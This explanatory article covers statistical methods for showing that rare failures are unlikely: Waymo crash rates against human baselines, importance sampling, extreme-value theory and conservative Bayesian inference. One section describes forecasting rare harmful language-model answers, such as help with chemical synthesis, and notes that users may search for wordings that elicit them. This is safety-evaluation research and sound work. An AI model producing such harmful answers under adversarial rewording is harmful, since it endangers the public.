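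Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its three serious crashes could include zero to three fatal ones. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.09 deaths.) At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

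| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles, 95% confidence | Share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 79% |
| 2 | 2.32 | 105% |
| 3 | 2.86 | 130% |

Waymo could claim a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers with one fatal crash, but not with two. This comparison depends on a human rate from four areas in earlier years. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman think robotaxis still need hundreds of millions more miles to show that they save lives.

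### Why common crashes don't settle the fatality rate

When fatal crashes are too few to compare directly, one option is to estimate their number from more common crashes. About one in 184 of the human crashes in the IIHS data was fatal. If the same share held for Waymo, we would expect 0.35 of its 64 crashes to be fatal, about a third of the number of fatal crashes for human drivers over the same distance.

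The share may not be the same. Suppose the software has a flaw that causes one fatal crash every 40 million miles on average and no other crashes. The flaw alone would give Waymo a higher fatal crash rate than human drivers, but it would raise Waymo's overall crash rate by only 2%. It would also have a 29% chance of causing no crashes in 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues recorded no fatal Waymo crashes in that distance, but a car with the human fatality rate would have a one-in-three chance of having none either.

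The share could also be lower than for people. Waymo argues that its software doesn't speed, drink or get distracted, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the ways people cause fatal crashes, but it can't reveal new ways that software might cause them.

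The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries without making a crash less likely.

### Which miles can engineers add together?

Waymo's total combines many software versions and five metropolitan areas. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Chambers makes the same point with the example of Cloudflare, an internet company where one faulty firewall rule took a large part of the web offline in July 2019.

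Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a technology, and even from different manufacturers' emergency brakes. It adds that recent miles make up most of its total and that it approves each new release through a separate safety process. Teoh and colleagues provide some independent support. Earlier studies of Waymo's cars found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, so the advantage has lasted through years of updates.

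That record makes it unlikely that a typical update greatly increases common crashes, but even a tiny change could matter for fatal ones. If an update changes what happens in one mile in a million, the total variation rule allows up to 100 additional fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about 45 times the human rate. An assessor who trusted only miles driven with the current version would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or 34 weeks of Waymo's driving with no updates. For the common crashes that IIHS counted, one week would usually be enough, because Waymo would have about five and human drivers about 16.

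New cities also limit pooling. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns that past results predict less each time a company expands its operating area. Waymo points to Atlanta, where its cars had no serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1.2. But a car no safer than a human driver would have a 30% chance of the same record. Teoh and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. As with new warehouses, the support for a claim about a new city depends on the number of places sampled. Here there are five areas, which Waymo did not choose at random.

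The third objection concerns the human baseline. Koopman points out that the average driver includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without modern safety features, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. Baselines can differ widely. For San Francisco, IIHS gives a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo gives 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. It also counts more of its own crashes as injury crashes, so the overall results are almost the same, with IIHS finding 81% fewer injury crashes and Waymo 82% fewer.

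Waymo argues that the average driver is the right baseline for measuring its effect on today's roads, and says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021). The study answers the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers.

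With so few serious crashes, a different baseline can reverse the result. A report by Impact NYC found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire drivers but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller (2026) says that finding is wrong. Companies can also leave out crashes that were someone else's fault. Koopman warns in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that people sometimes say "no fatal crashes" when they mean "no at-fault fatal crashes". Waymo's published comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

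None of these objections refutes the large reduction in common crashes. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors.

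### Simulating mostly dangerous runs

Engineers who can't collect millions of runs can try to get more information from each one. In importance sampling, they simulate situations from a distribution q in which failures are common. They then weight each failure by its likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how common situation x is in ordinary operation:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail.

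Suppose people's walking speeds follow a bell curve, and the robot fails only when someone walks at least 4.75 standard deviations faster than average, which happens about once in a million runs. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 million ordinary simulated runs. If the engineers instead centre the simulated speeds on the threshold, about half the runs fail. Each failure is then given less weight to correct for the shift, so one right at the threshold counts as 0.000012 of a failure. This method needs about 540 runs for the same precision.

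Importance sampling replaces the missing data with an assumption about how common extreme situations are. If real walking speeds vary 10% more than the engineers assumed, failures are almost eight times as common as estimated. The engineers also have to know which situations cause failures. If the robot fails just as often with unusually slow people, perhaps because it mistakes them for shelves, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. The 540 runs would almost certainly include no such person, so the estimate would look just as precise.

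Subset simulation searches for failures in stages. Engineers simulate 1,000 runs, keep the 10% that come closest to failing, and use them to generate 1,000 new runs that come at least as close. After six stages, they reach events with a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, using only 6,000 runs. This works if the safety score falls gradually before a failure. If a scanner suddenly cuts out, for example, there are no near misses for the search to follow. The method also assumes that the simulator behaves like the real machine.

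### Learning from near misses

A physical margin helps because it makes near misses measurable. Suppose two robots each complete 3,000 runs without coming within 0.5 m of a person. One never comes closer than 0.9 m, while the other often comes within 0.51 m. The zero-failure rule gives both the same upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the engineers also record the smallest distance in each run, they can see that the second robot is closer to failing.

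Extreme-value theory uses such measurements to estimate the chance of events beyond the recorded data. For most common distributions, the chance that an error already above a high threshold exceeds it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. A positive ξ makes very large errors more likely, and a negative ξ means errors have a maximum size.

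Take the exponential prediction errors from earlier, which average 8 cm. An error above 1.1 m then has a probability of about one in a million. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 runs and fit the formula to the 50 largest errors, which are those above about 0.24 m. With σ at its true value of 8 cm, the estimate depends on ξ as follows:

| Fitted ξ | Estimated chance of an error above 1.1 m |
|---|---|
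| −0.1 | zero |
| 0 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | over 30 in a million |

With only 50 large errors, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish these three cases. With 50,000 runs, a sixtieth of the three million, it falls to 0.02. The estimates one standard error either side of the truth are then about 0.3 and 3 in a million, which is precise enough to be useful.

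The extrapolation assumes that the largest errors have the same causes as the recorded ones. If a rack completely hides a person in one run in 100,000, the problem will probably not appear in 50,000 runs, and it can't be inferred from the other errors.

The warehouse robot cannot use a margin of 1.1 m because the aisles allow at most 0.40 m. The prediction error would exceed 0.40 m in about 0.7% of runs.

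### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A chatbot can pass thousands of test questions and then fail after release, when it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory to estimate this risk. For each test question, the researchers measure the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful answer. This lets them identify near misses, which are questions with an unusually high p, even if the model never gives the harmful answer in the test.

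The researchers convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p). The highest converted value rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, and they extend that line to the scale of deployment. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻¹², and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. In this example, each tenfold increase in questions halves the exponent, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of 10⁻³, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 3%.

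In tests, such forecasts predicted harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the researchers had sampled. The method assumes that the line stays straight and that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. The second assumption fails when people search for a wording that produces a harmful answer.

### Adding evidence from before the test

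Engineers usually have evidence about a controller beyond its test record, which may include design reviews, proofs about parts of the software and results from similar machines. Strigini argues that taking this evidence into account is more realistic than the calculation by Kalra and Paddock, because nobody would build a driverless car without many precautions. Strigini's group therefore studied how much driving without failures adds to the confidence engineers already have.

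Their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement of that earlier confidence. Suppose the engineers are θ sure that the failure rate is at most η, which is well below the limit ε. The method considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. In that distribution, a good controller fails at exactly the rate η and a bad one fails only just more often than ε, which makes them as hard to tell apart as possible. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most ε is at least

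θ(1 − η)ⁿ / [θ(1 − η)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

For a limit of one in a million and an η of one in ten million, reaching 95% confidence takes the following number of runs:

| Earlier confidence θ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

Engineers who start 90% sure therefore need less than a third of the three million runs, but most of their final confidence comes from the earlier evidence. After 10,000 clean runs, their confidence has risen only from 90% to 90.1%. If they were too optimistic about the design, a test of that size will rarely reveal the mistake.

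The earlier evidence also has to support a failure rate well below the limit. If it makes the engineers 90% sure only that the robot meets the limit, η equals ε and the formula still gives 90% after any number of clean runs. In the least favourable case, the robot is either exactly at the limit or just above it. Its chance of passing is almost the same either way, so a pass gives the engineers almost no evidence that it meets the limit.
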